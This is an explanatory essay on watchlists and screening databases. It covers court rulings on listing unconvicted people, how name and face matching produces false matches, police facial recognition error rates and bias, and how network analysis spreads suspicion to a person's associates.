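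That was a compromise, as Maciej Szpunar, the court's adviser in the case, had concluded that the ministry must erase the data, according to MLex's *Storing staff data from an investigative probe is personal data* (2025). The judges also held that the EU's main directive on equal treatment at work did not apply to the refusal to promote him, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-312/24 / Judgment* (2026). That directive covers grounds such as religion, disability and age, but not having once been a suspect.

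The ruling could make it harder for companies like LSEG, which lists people based on press reports of arrests, to justify their entries. If Article 10 covers a mere suspect, a company's own "legitimate interests" are not enough, and it also needs a law that authorises the entry. LSEG says that it has one. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation will help banks make that argument, but a company that sells data to banks is in a different position, and the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on such a company.

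Such a company might instead claim to be a kind of publisher. A Swedish business that sold access to a database of criminal judgments made this argument after a man convicted in 2011 asked it to erase his data and it did so only when its own storage policy required. Under Swedish law, the business's right to free expression left him only a claim for defamation. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-199/24* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that putting convictions online for payment is not, in principle, journalism. A country may not limit the convicted person to a defamation claim, and the man can use the GDPR's own remedies, including damages.

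This is close to the reverse of *Paul v. Davis*, in which the possibility of a defamation suit was a reason to refuse Davis any other remedy. The Swedish ruling may not settle the matter for screening databases. The judges associated journalism with checking facts, editing content and informing the public. World-Check's researchers check and edit, so LSEG could claim to meet more of these conditions than the Swedish firm, but it informs paying subscribers, not the public.

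### Prevention or punishment

Defenders of wide lists take the narrow reading of the presumption of innocence. They say it does not apply to watchlists, which help officials guard against future crimes rather than punish past ones. The state constantly has to act on suspicion. Police could not question, follow or arrest anyone if they had to treat every person as innocent until a verdict. A list restricted to convicted terrorists would not have stopped Abdulmutallab, who had no conviction when he boarded the plane to Detroit with a bomb.

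American judges have long taken this view of lists. When the Supreme Court considered the Attorney General's list of "Communist" organisations in 1951, Justice Stanley Reed accepted that listing could damage a group's prestige and income, but thought it deprived the group of no liberty because it neither punished the group nor prohibited its activities. Reed dissented, but the majority in *Paul v. Davis* later relied on his reasoning. Someone who holds this view can still want accurate lists and a quick way off them. On this view, an innocent person on a list has suffered a mistake about risk, and should get a correction instead of a trial.

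Critics reply that calling a punishment a precaution does not make it one. In 1946 the Supreme Court struck down an act of Congress that stopped the pay of three named officials whom a House subcommittee had found guilty of "subversive activity". Congress could have said it was only protecting the government from disloyal staff, but the Court called the act a bill of attainder, a law that punishes particular people without a trial. The European Court of Human Rights also considers a measure's nature and severity, not only the name a state gives it.

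The critics' argument works best when it combines severity with blame. Severity alone isn't enough, because quarantine is severe but implies no wrongdoing, and nobody thinks it punishes the patient. A criminal sentence both imposes a loss on people and condemns them for something they did. The state does both, without a trial, to an unconvicted person it puts on the No Fly List under the official term "known terrorist". By the same test, a DNA profile that nobody looks at unless it matches is hardly a punishment. Davis is a harder case, because the police condemned him in plain words but left the consequences to shopkeepers and his employer.

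Both arguments have a problem when a list puts everyone under one heading, such as "suspicious" or "heightened risk". Suppose a list gives the same label to 1,000 Californians arrested for felonies, of whom courts would convict 612. A bank that knows that figure but sees only the label would reasonably put the chance that any one of them has a conviction at about 61%. For someone in Osei's position the correct figure is zero, and the police or the prosecutor knew it. A defender who cares about prevention should object to this as much as Osei does, because the label hides the information the bank needs to match its precautions to the risk. The Louisville flyer had the same fault, since its covering note said that the people pictured had been arrested in the past two years "or have been active in various criminal fields", so a store detective could not tell which of them were thieves.

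Defenders could cite Waller's point that sorting people by how innocent they seem creates its own stigma, but that point doesn't apply to a list that a bank clerk reads. It made some sense for DNA, where a computer does the comparing and no one sees a name until there is a match. Sorting by case outcome also doesn't require the police to judge how innocent someone seems.

The mixed list also causes problems for critics. It includes people whom the presumption no longer protects, such as a fraudster who finished a sentence ten years ago. If that entry is a punishment, it adds to a sentence that a court considered sufficient, but this objection has nothing to do with the presumption of innocence. The list may also include a minister's daughter, whom nobody has accused of anything. If "heightened risk" does not accuse her, critics have to explain how it accuses Osei. They can answer that a label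 means whatever its readers take it to mean, and that a reader who also finds a cocaine arrest will take it differently. That is plausible, but the argument then depends on how bank staff read these entries, which nobody seems to have measured.

Removing unconvicted people would not be simple either, because it would leave a list of convicts and politicians and make the label more damaging for any innocent person who stayed on it by mistake. European law mostly calls for distinguishing unconvicted people from convicts instead. For Osei, "arrested, no charge" is accurate and much fairer than "suspicious", but a cautious bank may still turn him away because of it.

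## How a name or face is matched to a listed person

Before a bank can turn Martin Osei away because of a listing, it has to work out whether he is the person listed. The same problem affects people who have never been arrested, because screening software flags anyone whose details are similar enough to those on a record. A potential match is a result that somebody still has to confirm, and a false match is one that turns out to be a different person.

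OpenSanctions publishes its code and scoring rules, so outsiders can follow a match from start to finish.

### From a name to an alert

Suppose the bank searches for Osei in a database that holds a record for Martyn Osey, an invented arms dealer who is 61 and lives abroad.

The software first splits the name into parts and labels each as a first name, a surname or, for companies, a legal form such as "LLC". OpenSanctions' *Rosetta, not Roulette* (2025) explains that the software converts a foreign script into Latin letters only where the conversion is reliable. Otherwise it compares names in their own script and uses tables of equivalent spellings to connect one script to another.

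Next, a quick search selects records that might match. It has to be broad, because a record it misses is never scored.

The software then measures how alike the names are. A common measure is edit distance, the number of letters that someone would have to change, add or delete to turn one name into the other. Dividing by the length of the shorter name gives a score:

similarity = 1 − (edits ÷ length of the shorter name)

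Changing two letters turns "Martin Osei" into "Martyn Osey". Each name has 11 characters including the space, so the similarity is 1 − 2/11, or about 0.82.

Filler words easily distort this measure when it is used on its own. "Sparkles Business Corporation" and "Sporks Business Corporation" score 89% because they are three edits apart and the shorter name has 27 characters. Without the two shared words, the same three edits apply to a six-letter name, and the score drops to 50%. OpenSanctions therefore sets aside the words it recognises and applies edit distance only to the rest. For people, it compares first names only with first names and surnames only with surnames, and gives the surname extra weight.

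Other suppliers score names differently, and the method can determine who gets flagged. In *Sample screening hit*, a help page from the screening company Salv, a name scores 0.93 when the software compares it whole and 0.641 when it compares the parts. Salv uses the higher figure, so at a threshold of 0.92 the customer is a potential match. The US Treasury's public search tool relies partly on Soundex, which compares how names sound. When the Treasury added another algorithm in January 2021, its sanctions office, OFAC, warned in *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021) that results might change and recommended that users repeat their tests. A customer could become a potential match because of the new algorithm, even if neither the customer's details nor the list had changed.

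Other details can lower the score. OpenSanctions' *Matching algorithms* lists penalties of 0.20 for links to different countries, 0.20 for different recorded genders, and at least 0.15 for different birth years. If the bank scored names by edit distance and then applied these penalties, Osei's 0.82 would fall to 0.62 because he and Osey live in different countries, and then to 0.47 or less because their birth years differ. But the software can apply a penalty only if both records contain the detail. If Osey's record has no country or date of birth, Osei's score stays at 0.82.

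The bank compares the final score with a threshold. The default is 0.7, and OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm* suggests 0.8 or 0.85 for customers who want fewer false matches. Someone with the same name as a listed person but a different country would score 0.80, so a threshold of 0.85 would clear them, but 0.7 or 0.8 would not. With a higher threshold, the bank also misses more listed people whose names it has spelled differently. OFAC (2014) declines to recommend a threshold for its own search tool and leaves users to set one based on their risk assessments.

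Finally, a person reviews the alert. OFAC's *Weak Aliases* tells staff to first check which list produced the hit, since it may be a list of politicians or another country's list. The reviewer also needs identifying data to compare, so the American terrorist watchlist requires enough of it to tell people apart. At a traffic stop, the officer is supposed to telephone the Threat Screening Center for this check. But The Washington Times (2026) reported that 12 of 21 police officials told GAO their officers did not consistently call when they should have. Without the call, an officer may treat a namesake as a terrorism suspect.

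### Names that are harder to match

Arabic and Hebrew leave many vowels unwritten, so people choose different vowels when they write the same name in Latin letters. OpenSanctions' entry for Abdul Karim includes "abdelkarim", "abdülkerim" and versions in Cyrillic, Bengali, Japanese and Chinese. "Abdelkarim" and "abdulkerim" are the same name, but only 80% alike by edit distance. OpenSanctions has taken about 161,000 names from Wikidata, with 1.16 million spellings in total. Such a table helps a bank find a listed person under another spelling, but it also matches the first name of everyone called Abdelkarim or Abdülkerim to that of a listed Abdul Karim.

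OpenSanctions' *More than a Technical Problem* (2025) describes how different Chinese names can end up with the same spelling in Latin letters, because the conversion loses information. The company acknowledges higher error rates for Arabic, Farsi, Burmese, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and many Indian scripts, especially when a bank supplies only a name.

Neural networks may handle such variation better. OpenSanctions considers them very good at finding candidates but less suited to ruling out false ones. It chose fixed rules so that the same search always gives the same result and a bank can explain that result to its regulator.

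Common names cause errors even when everyone spells them correctly. If one in 5,000 of a bank's customers shares a listed person's first name and surname, a name-only search of ten million customers will flag 2,000 people for that one record. A listed person with a rare name may cause no false matches.

Matches also depend on which names are on the list. The analysis of leaked data from the American terrorist watchlist found that almost all the names were Muslim, so a traveller called Mohammed Ahmed can resemble far more entries than one called Martin Osei. The software may flag Ahmed more often even if it applies the same rules to both men.

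### Rare targets

Even accurate software produces mostly false matches when very few of the people it checks are on the list. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's 10 million customers are on the list, and its software finds 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others.

| | Customers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Truly listed | 1,000 | 950 |
| Not listed | 9,999,000 | 49,995 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 50,945 |

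Only 950 of the 50,945 flags, under 2%, are correct. The software clears 99.5% of the unlisted customers, but there are so many of them that the 0.5% it wrongly flags far outnumber the listed people.

Even if the software caught all 1,000 listed customers, only about 2% of its flags would still be correct. If it instead wrongly flagged a tenth as many unlisted customers, the share would rise to about 16%. A second detail such as a date of birth therefore helps most by ruling out unlisted customers.

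Reviewing every flag would take about 8,500 hours at ten minutes each. A reviewer who dismissed them all unread would be right 98% of the time but would miss every listed customer. A bank might accept this workload, since a false match does the customer little harm if staff clear it in ten minutes. The customer is harmed when the bank freezes the account before reviewing the flag, or refuses the customer to avoid the work.

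The American terrorist watchlist does much better than this example. Of the people whom screeners flag as potential matches, 40% turn out not to be the listed person, according to the Oversight Board's 2025 report, as summarised by Just Security. Airlines and border officers usually have a passport and date of birth, which probably explains part of the difference. Still, 40% is a lot when a potential match can lead to a search or detention. A correct match also does not show that the government was right to list the person.

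The Board recommended checking whether the identifying-data requirement that the government introduced in 2023 reduces these mistakes. The 40% figure came out in January 2025, only about a year after agencies began applying the requirement to the whole list, so it may not be a good measure of the requirement's effect.

### TransUnion v. Ramirez

TransUnion, an American credit reference agency, sells reports on people's finances to banks, landlords and car dealers. In 2002 it began offering to check consumers against OFAC's sanctions list, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Clarifies Circuit Split*, a law firm's case summary. If a consumer's first and last names matched those of a listed person, the credit report described the consumer as a "potential match". TransUnion compared only names (Constitutional Law Reporter, 2021). Checking dates of birth as well would presumably have cleared many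 of these consumers.

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. The dealership told him he could not buy on credit because he was on the government's "terrorist list". His name was similar but not identical to a name on OFAC's list, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue* (2021).

Ramirez sued for himself and 8,184 others under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to use reasonable procedures to keep their reports accurate. A jury awarded $60 million, and an appeal court reduced it to $40 million. In June 2021 the Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four. It ruled that only people whom a violation of the Act had concretely harmed could seek damages in federal court. On the accuracy claim, only the 1,853 class members whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses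 met that test. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files but could not seek damages for it in federal court.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared an alert that stays in a company's files to a defamatory letter left in its writer's desk drawer. The comparison is fair as far as reputation goes, since nobody had read the alert. But TransUnion, unlike the letter's writer, sold the information it held and would have sent the alert to the next lender who asked for a report. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting with the Court's three liberals, thought it plainly harmful to receive a mailing that links you to a list of terrorists and drug traffickers, as class members had. He also argued that Congress had given each of them a right to have their file handled accurately.

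State courts have their own rules on who may sue and may still hear such claims. In federal court, a person in the position of the 6,332 cannot sue until a bank or dealer has seen the error.

### Matching faces to a police watchlist

Face-matching software turns a photograph into a set of numbers and scores how similar two sets are. As with names, users set a threshold and a person is supposed to check the result. British police mainly use live systems, which compare people walking past a camera with a watchlist, and retrospective searches, which compare an image from an investigation with stored custody photographs. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live systems in March 2026, according to POST.

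London's Metropolitan Police publishes the results of each live facial recognition deployment. Its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists a match threshold of 0.64 and watchlists of roughly 15,000 to 19,000 faces. Between January and 7 September, the cameras scanned about four million faces, counting repeat passers-by, and produced about 2,400 alerts. The force confirmed 13 as false and recorded about 40 others as probably correct but unconfirmed. Even if all of those 40 were wrong, about 98% of the alerts identified the right person.

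These results are far better than the imaginary bank's because the cameras gave a false alert for only about one face in 310,000, and because the force mostly sends them to crime hotspots, where it expects to find wanted people. When British Transport Police tried live matching at busy London stations, it scanned over 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). One false alert is about what the Metropolitan Police's figures would predict, though it is too few to measure a rate. Neither force's figures show how many listed people walked past unrecognised.

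A correct alert means only that the passer-by is the person on the list. Only just over half of the alerts in the 2026 figures led to an arrest, partly because the list includes people whom police don't want to arrest, such as offenders they are checking for compliance with court-ordered conditions. Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, cites this as evidence that the cameras do not mainly find serious wanted criminals. Supporters can point to the roughly 2,500 wanted people whom the cameras helped police arrest between the start of 2024 and May 2026, as reported in Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). Some were suspects in violent and sexual offences.

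The watchlist also mixes unconvicted suspects with convicted people. Of the 962 people arrested through live matching in the year to September 2025, courts wanted 549 and the Metropolitan Police wanted 347, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. People wanted by a court can include defendants who missed a hearing and offenders who broke the terms of a sentence. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reported over 1,400 arrests, with more than 1,000 people charged or cautioned, and called them "criminals". A charge is not a conviction, so on the wide reading of the presumption of innocence the force should not have used that word for all of them.

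### Errors that fall on some groups

In the same year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police recorded ten false alerts from more than three million faces, and eight of the ten people were Black. The force told the BBC that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on who walked past the cameras. If half of the people scanned were Black, chance alone would produce eight or more Black people among ten false alerts about one time in 18. If a quarter were Black, it would happen about one time in 2,400. About one Londoner in seven is Black. The share is higher in some of the places where police put the cameras, but it seems unlikely to average a half. The software may not be the only cause, because a watchlist with many Black faces gives a Black passer-by more chances of resembling somebody on it.

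Police arrested none of the ten, but a false alert can still be unpleasant. South East Londoner reported that officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he showed them several identity documents. The alert was only a reason to check who he was, so the documents should have been enough for the officers to let him go.

Retrospective searches have shown much larger differences. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software that searches the Police National Database. Searches for people who were not in the database still returned a match 5.5% of the time for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people, DIGIT reported. The laboratory found the bias in a limited set of circumstances, so the figures do not describe every search.

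Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that forces successfully lobbied to use a setting known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate one produced fewer potential suspects. The extra faces were disproportionately those of innocent people from particular groups, though a detective with no other lead may reasonably prefer ten doubtful faces to none. The data protection regulator, the ICO, did not hear of the bias until late November 2025, which it called disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Essex Police paused its live facial recognition cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. The Home Office has since chosen a different algorithm for a new national service.

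The forces defend their searches by saying that trained staff check the results, but in November 2026 the police inspectorate reported problems with these checks. Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence and not evidence, and some made too few inquiries before acting on one, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report. In a small number of cases this led to inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that staff ran searches with blurred images or images showing several faces, and that forces were still keeping custody photographs they should have deleted.

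## How links between people spread suspicion

Once a bank or a police officer has matched Martin Osei to the right record, the software may also show the people linked to him. An arrest in a colleague's car can then draw attention to people who were not there, and the colleague's later crimes can draw attention to Osei.

### Points and lines

An analyst draws each person as a point and each link as a line between two points. The information comes from arrest reports, company registers, phone records, bank transfers and the notes of officers who saw two people together. The report of Osei's arrest alone supplies three points, for Osei, the driver and the second passenger, and three lines connecting them to one another.

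Police drew such networks by hand long before computers could. Sparrow (1991), in *The application of network analysis to criminal intelligence*, described the usual method, the Anacapa chart. It shows people as circles, confirmed relationships as solid lines and unconfirmed ones as dotted lines. The analyst placed the person with the most known associates in the middle.

A line between two people on a network chart shows only that they have something in common, and each kind of link can mislead in a different way.

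| Link | What it may wrongly imply |
|---|---|
| Shared arrest | That both took part in the offence, when one knew nothing about it |
| Shared address | That they live together, when they rented the same flat years apart |
| Shared company | That they do business together, when they have never met |
| Phone call | That the phones' owners know each other, when somebody dialled a wrong number |
| Family tie | That they are close, when they haven't spoken for years |

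Shenvi, Bunnin and Smith (2020) make a similar point about terrorism investigations in *A Bayesian decision support system for counteracting activities of terrorist groups*. They write that family and work ties need not be malicious but can make it easier for people to collaborate later. The man who bombed the Manchester Arena in 2017 had help from his brother, whom a court found guilty. Police would be foolish to ignore family ties, even though most relatives of terrorists have done nothing wrong.

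Links also go out of date. Sparrow pointed out that every call or meeting has a date and that relationships grow stronger and weaker. A chart without dates will still show Osei as the driver's associate ten years after he changes jobs.

### Missing people and unclear edges

Sparrow thought police were neglecting network analysis, which he considered useful. One measure he recommended, betweenness, counts how many of the shortest routes between other people pass through a given person. Someone with a high score may be the only connection between a drug supplier and a dozen dealers, so arresting that person could disrupt the network more than arresting any of the dealers.

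But he warned that police data on criminal networks are always incomplete, and that the gaps result from investigators' choices. If detectives follow the driver for a month and ignore the second passenger, they will record more contacts for the driver, even if the passenger is the bigger dealer. An analyst who then puts the driver at the centre of the chart may persuade the detectives to keep following the driver.

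In *The Complexity of Crime Network Data*, Rostami and Mondani (2015) measured how much a network depends on the data used to build it. They built two networks for one Stockholm street gang, one from the police surveillance register and the other from records of people suspected of the same crimes. The surveillance network had 234 people and the crime network 311, but only 64 people were in both. One man, whom police intelligence placed among the gang's top leaders, had more contacts than any other member in the crime network but none in the surveillance network. Across the gang, a member's number of contacts in one network was a poor guide to the number in the other (a correlation of 0.27, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The study covers a single gang, so the mismatch may be smaller elsewhere. Rostami and Mondani also note that people suspected of a crime together may include someone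 innocent.

It is also hard to say where a criminal network ends. Sparrow observed that organised crime families are often related to each other, and that some criminals matter because they connect several groups. The analyst has to decide which links count. Including colleagues will bring in Osei and perhaps every electrician at the firm, while requiring a shared conviction will leave them all out.

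### Growth by hops

A hop is one step along a link, so Osei is one hop from the driver and Osei's sister is two. Suppose police list 100 people who each have 20 contacts, and no two of them share a contact. One hop adds 2,000 people. Each of those people also has 20 contacts, but one is the listed person who led police to them, so the second hop adds 19 people for each, or 38,000 more. A third would add 722,000.

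These are upper limits, because people who know each other usually share friends. Still, the number of hops matters far more than the length of the original list. According to *Detrimental network effects in privacy*, the USA Patriot Act let intelligence agencies collect the phone records of people up to three hops from a suspect, until a 2015 change reduced the limit to two. In the example, that change would cut the number of people within reach by 722,000, to 40,100.

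Suppose the 100 listed people are Californians arrested for felonies. At the state's 2025 rates, courts would not convict about 39 of them. Those 39 would bring in up to 780 people at one hop and 14,820 more at two, all recorded because of someone whom no court found guilty in that case.

Police can treat more distant contacts more cautiously. West Midlands PCC's *Social Network Analysis Primer* (2021), a paper for the elected commissioner who oversees the police around Birmingham, gives the example of a suspect, A, who knows B, who knows C. Both B and C may interest investigators, but the paper calls for additional evidence before anyone infers an actual association between A and C. That seems a sensible rule, though people in B's position may need some protection too, such as Osei, who is only one link from the driver.

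### How a score spreads

Analysts can also turn links into a score, so that people near a listed person receive part of that person's risk. A simple formula shows how this works:

s = (1 − a)y + aWs

Here *s* is the set of everyone's scores. In *y*, each listed person has a 1 and everyone else a 0. *W* takes the average score of a person's contacts, and *a*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much that average counts. Each score depends on other people's scores, so the software repeats the calculation until the scores settle. Sparrow described a related measure called "business", in which each person passes on what they receive from others, with some loss at each step.

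Suppose a database holds only the driver and Osei, linked to each other. Prosecutors have charged the driver, so the driver is listed, and Osei is not. With *a* = 0.5, the formula becomes two equations:

driver = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × Osei

Osei = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × driver

The driver scores 2/3, and Osei scores 1/3 because he knows the driver. The driver scores less than 1 because Osei's score has half the weight in the driver's, and Osei is not listed. With *a* = 0.9, the scores would be about 0.53 and 0.47, which would barely distinguish the charged man from the colleague who accepted a lift.

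Then prosecutors drop the charge and the company deletes the listing. Both people now have 0 in *y*, so both scores fall to 0. This is the right result because the listing was the only reason either person had a score.

If staff correct the driver's record without recalculating Osei's score, he stays at 1/3 because of a listing that no longer exists. He also stays at 1/3 in the files of any bank that has already copied the score. He can't point to an error in his own record, since nobody ever accused him of anything in it.

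A stored score can even spread back to the person the company cleared. Suppose the next calculation puts Osei's old score of 1/3 into *y* as if it were a new fact about him. Osei then scores 2/9 and the driver 1/9. If the company keeps feeding each set of results into the next calculation, both scores settle at 1/6 instead of falling to 0.

Missing data distort the scores too. Suppose police also record 19 of Osei's ordinary friends, none of whom is listed or has any other recorded contact. While the driver is listed, Osei's score falls from 1/3 to 1/60, because the driver is now one of his twenty contacts. Without those records, Osei looks twenty times riskier only because the police know less about him.

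### What networks can predict

Networks do carry information, as a study of shootings in Chicago shows. In *Modeling Contagion Through Social Networks to Explain and Predict Gunshot Violence* (2017), Green, Horel and Papachristos used police records of 1,189,225 arrests between 2006 and 2014 to link people whom police had arrested together. The largest connected group had 138,163 people, about 30% of everyone arrested. It included 9,773 gunshot victims, about two thirds of all the victims in the city's records for those years.

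The researchers then treated gun violence like a disease that spreads through contact. In their model, each shooting raises the risk for people close to the victim in the network, and the extra risk fades with time. They attributed 63% of the gunshot injuries in the group to this spread. On average, these victims were shot 125 days after the person who "infected" them.

To test the predictions, they had three versions of the model pick the 1% of the group at highest risk on each day.

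| What the model used | Share of gunshot injuries that fell on the 1% it picked |
|---|---|
| Demographic information | 4.3% |
| Spread through the network | 5.3% |
| Both | 6.5% |

Picking people at random would catch about 1%, so the combined model did more than six times better than chance and about 50% better than demographics alone. Later figures from the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research also show victims clustering. About 51% of the people shot in Chicago between Father's Day and the Fourth of July in 2020 belonged to 108 small networks.

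The 63% is more open to question. Charles Branas, an epidemiologist who wrote an editorial accompanying the study, told PBS that it was one of the first papers to prove that gun violence "functions like a disease". But friends often share a neighbourhood and the same enemies. If a rival gang shoots two friends three months apart, a contagion model may count the first shooting as the cause of the second when the feud explains both. This error matters for understanding violence, though the prediction can be useful either way.

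The daily predictions are also weak for any one person. The model picked about 1,380 people a day for nine years, or about 4.5 million picks, and roughly one in 6,200 of those picks (728 in all) matched a gunshot injury. A city could reasonably offer help to 1,380 people on these odds, but nobody could say that a particular one of them was about to be shot.

The study predicted who would be shot, not who would fire the gun. Green stressed to Communications of the ACM that the team had modelled the victims of gun violence, which made the work a matter for public health. The researchers recommend offering likely victims social services and advise against extra police surveillance. This is very different from how Chicago's police used their list, which ranked people by risk.

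Predictions about crime have the same gap between the group and the person. Suppose 30% of a convicted dealer's contacts also sell drugs, compared with 2% of the public. Detectives would be right to look at the contacts first. Yet 70% of the contacts don't sell drugs, and the link to the dealer can't show which ones, because they all have it. To learn whether Osei is a dealer, detectives need evidence about Osei, such as a sale or a payment. *On The Network You Keep* (Shokat Fadaee, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2015) uses whole networks instead of individuals to try to tell suspects from convicts.

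Basu, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *A Novel Graph Analytic Approach to Monitor Terrorist Networks*, nevertheless propose that police watch suspects' friends, because there are too few agents to follow every suspect. Following one suspect around the clock in France can take 20 agents, and the French authorities were reportedly monitoring about 15,000 people in 2016. The researchers assume that friends will notice when someone starts planning an attack. They look for the smallest set of people to watch that gives every member of the network a different combination of watched contacts. The combination of watched people who pick up signs of a plot then identifies the plotter. In the network behind the Paris attacks of November 2015, watching five of the ten people would have been enough.

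The saving is attractive, but the researchers drew the network after the attack, when everyone knew which ten people belonged in it. Before an attack, police would be choosing among thousands of suspects' friends, most of whom would probably be innocent. The method also works only if the friends know something. Osei shared a car with a man who had cocaine under the seat, and Osei says he didn't know it was there.

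### People recorded without police contact

The sociologist Sarah Brayne spent two and a half years studying how the Los Angeles Police Department uses data. For *Big Data Surveillance* (2017), she interviewed and observed 75 people, including officers and analysts, and rode along on patrols. The department had begun using Palantir's software in 2011, which let officers search many databases at once and see the results as a network.

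An officer showed Brayne the network around a man whom police considered high-risk. Lines linked him to relatives, lovers, housemates, colleagues, people arrested with him, phones and cars. A person could appear in the network without ever having met a police officer. Brayne calls these people the "secondary surveillance network". Officers can set the software to alert them whenever someone in the network comes into contact with the police or another government agency.

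The network diagrams included people who had had no contact with the criminal justice system, although police and Palantir staff often told Brayne that such contact was necessary to be "in the system". Licence plate readers also brought in people without such contact, because they photograph every passing car. Her informants said they were also working on adding call data from pizza chains, including customers' names, addresses and phone numbers.

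Searches leave records as well. One detective checked how many times others had searched for a name in a national system, reasoning that the police rarely look up someone who is doing nothing wrong. "Just because you haven't been arrested doesn't mean you haven't been caught," he told Brayne. If several officers look up Osei because he appears next to the driver, his search count rises. A detective who sees the count, but not the reasons for the searches, may take it as a sign of guilt.

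The police also have a good case for these tools. After somebody left a body in a remote spot, a nearby plate reader had recorded three cars at about the right time, from Utah, New Mexico and Compton, a city near Los Angeles. Officers assumed that the Compton car was the most likely to be involved. A gang database listed its registered owner as a member of a gang at war with the victim's. They used this to obtain a search warrant and arrested a suspect. Without records of cars whose drivers were under no suspicion at the time, they might never have found the car.

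Brayne chose Los Angeles because its police were ahead of most others in using data, so her findings don't describe the typical force of 2017. She showed what the software allowed officers to do, but did not measure how often it led them to stop or search someone in the secondary network.

Immigration agencies follow links as well. Brayne listed ICE among Palantir's customers. *Detrimental network effects in privacy* describes how the US Border Patrol could use call logs to check a target's legal status and look for other people without status among the target's contacts. A phone call between cousins is not evidence of either one's immigration status, but it can lead an officer to check both.

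### Germany's limits on automated analysis

On 16 February 2023, Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police connect their databases in this way. It found the parts of both laws on preventing crime unconstitutional. The court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) summarises the judgment. Police in Hesse were using a platform called hessenDATA thousands of times a year to find relationships between people, places and events, while Hamburg had not yet used its almost identical law.

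The judges accepted much of the police's case, including that investigators of terrorism and organised crime face ever larger amounts of data and that software can find warnings a manual search would miss. But connecting old records can produce new information about a person. A witness statement, a parking fine and a phone number, for example, may reveal a good deal when combined, even if each reveals little alone. The judges therefore treated connecting records as a separate intrusion, on top of the original collection.

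The judges objected that the laws set almost no limits on the data or the methods. Police could build comprehensive profiles "with just one click". The laws did not distinguish people police had reason to suspect from everyone else, so a mistaken result could turn someone who had merely reported a burglary into a suspect. For powers this broad, the court requires an "identifiable danger" to something as important as life or liberty, not just a general hope of preventing crime.

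The level of danger required to justify an analysis depends on how intrusive it is. If a law restricts the data and methods so tightly that police learn nothing they could not realistically have found by slower manual work, it may be enough for them to use the data only for the purposes for which they collected it. The court therefore accepts the common defence that software only speeds up what detectives have always done, but only where the law ensures that this is true.

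Hamburg's provision became void at once. Hesse could keep using its own until 30 September 2023 at the latest, but only when officers suspected that a particularly serious offence had been committed and expected similar crimes that would endanger lives or the state. Officers had to write down their reasons each time and leave out data from sources such as phone taps, undercover agents and bugged homes.

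Germany still uses the technology. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, reports that the federal and state parliaments have responded to the ruling with various new rules, two of which already face constitutional complaints. Police in several states now use automated analysis, according to Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, and draft laws would extend it to the federal criminal police and to the Federal Police, who guard the borders. Rohrbach argues that the drafts do nothing to stop officers from searching far more data than they need.

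Parliaments could reduce the intrusion by limiting which databases the software may search. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why parliaments have made so little use of this option, since the court explained it to them at length. A law could, for example, let police search the records of convicted people and current suspects but not those of witnesses or people released without charge. But police would then miss an accomplice who appears in the files only as a witness.

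Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, objects to the preparation for searches, in which police copy data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into one permanent pool. Botta considers this a serious intrusion even if nobody ever runs a search, and argues that the laws are unconstitutional because they set no time limits for the pool and no threshold for putting someone in it. A police force could reply that it already held every record lawfully, but the pool still removes a practical protection. With separate files, an officer looking into the driver would have needed some reason to look for Osei.

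## An experiment in telling suspects from convicts by their networks

An officer who sees Martin Osei's network on a screen can look up which of his contacts have convictions. Shokat Fadaee and colleagues asked whether software could work this out from the pattern of links alone. That might be possible if people who were arrested but never convicted form differently shaped networks from convicts.

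Fadaee, Farajtabar and colleagues (2014), in *The network you keep*, presented the first version of the method, called Cliqster, at a conference in Beijing. Most of the team worked at Northeastern University in Boston, and one member, Nikos Passas, is a criminologist. A longer journal article followed in October 2015. It reported 97% accuracy in telling suspects from convicts, but for samples of 1,000 people at a time, and counting the links might have done nearly as well. The same accuracy for individuals would be remarkable, since so many arrest records have no outcome.

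### Five categories

The researchers combined records from World-Check, Interpol, the UN, OFAC, the news archive Factiva, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and various police websites. This gave them about 750,000 persons of interest with 3 million connections among them. They kept only the 531,717 people who fell into one of five categories.

| Category | Who belongs to it | People | Separate networks | Links per million possible pairs |
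|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious individuals | People on sanctions lists, or arrested or detained, but not convicted | 316,990 | 77,811 | 18 |
| Convicted individuals | People indicted, tried and convicted in court | 165,411 | 35,517 | 43 |
| Suspected terrorists | People suspected of committing or aiding terrorism | 31,817 | 5,016 | 207 |
| Politically exposed persons | Elected officials, party leaders, and current and former holders of political office | 13,776 | 4,947 | 153 |
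| Lawyers | People working in a legal profession | 3,723 | 1,492 | 622 |

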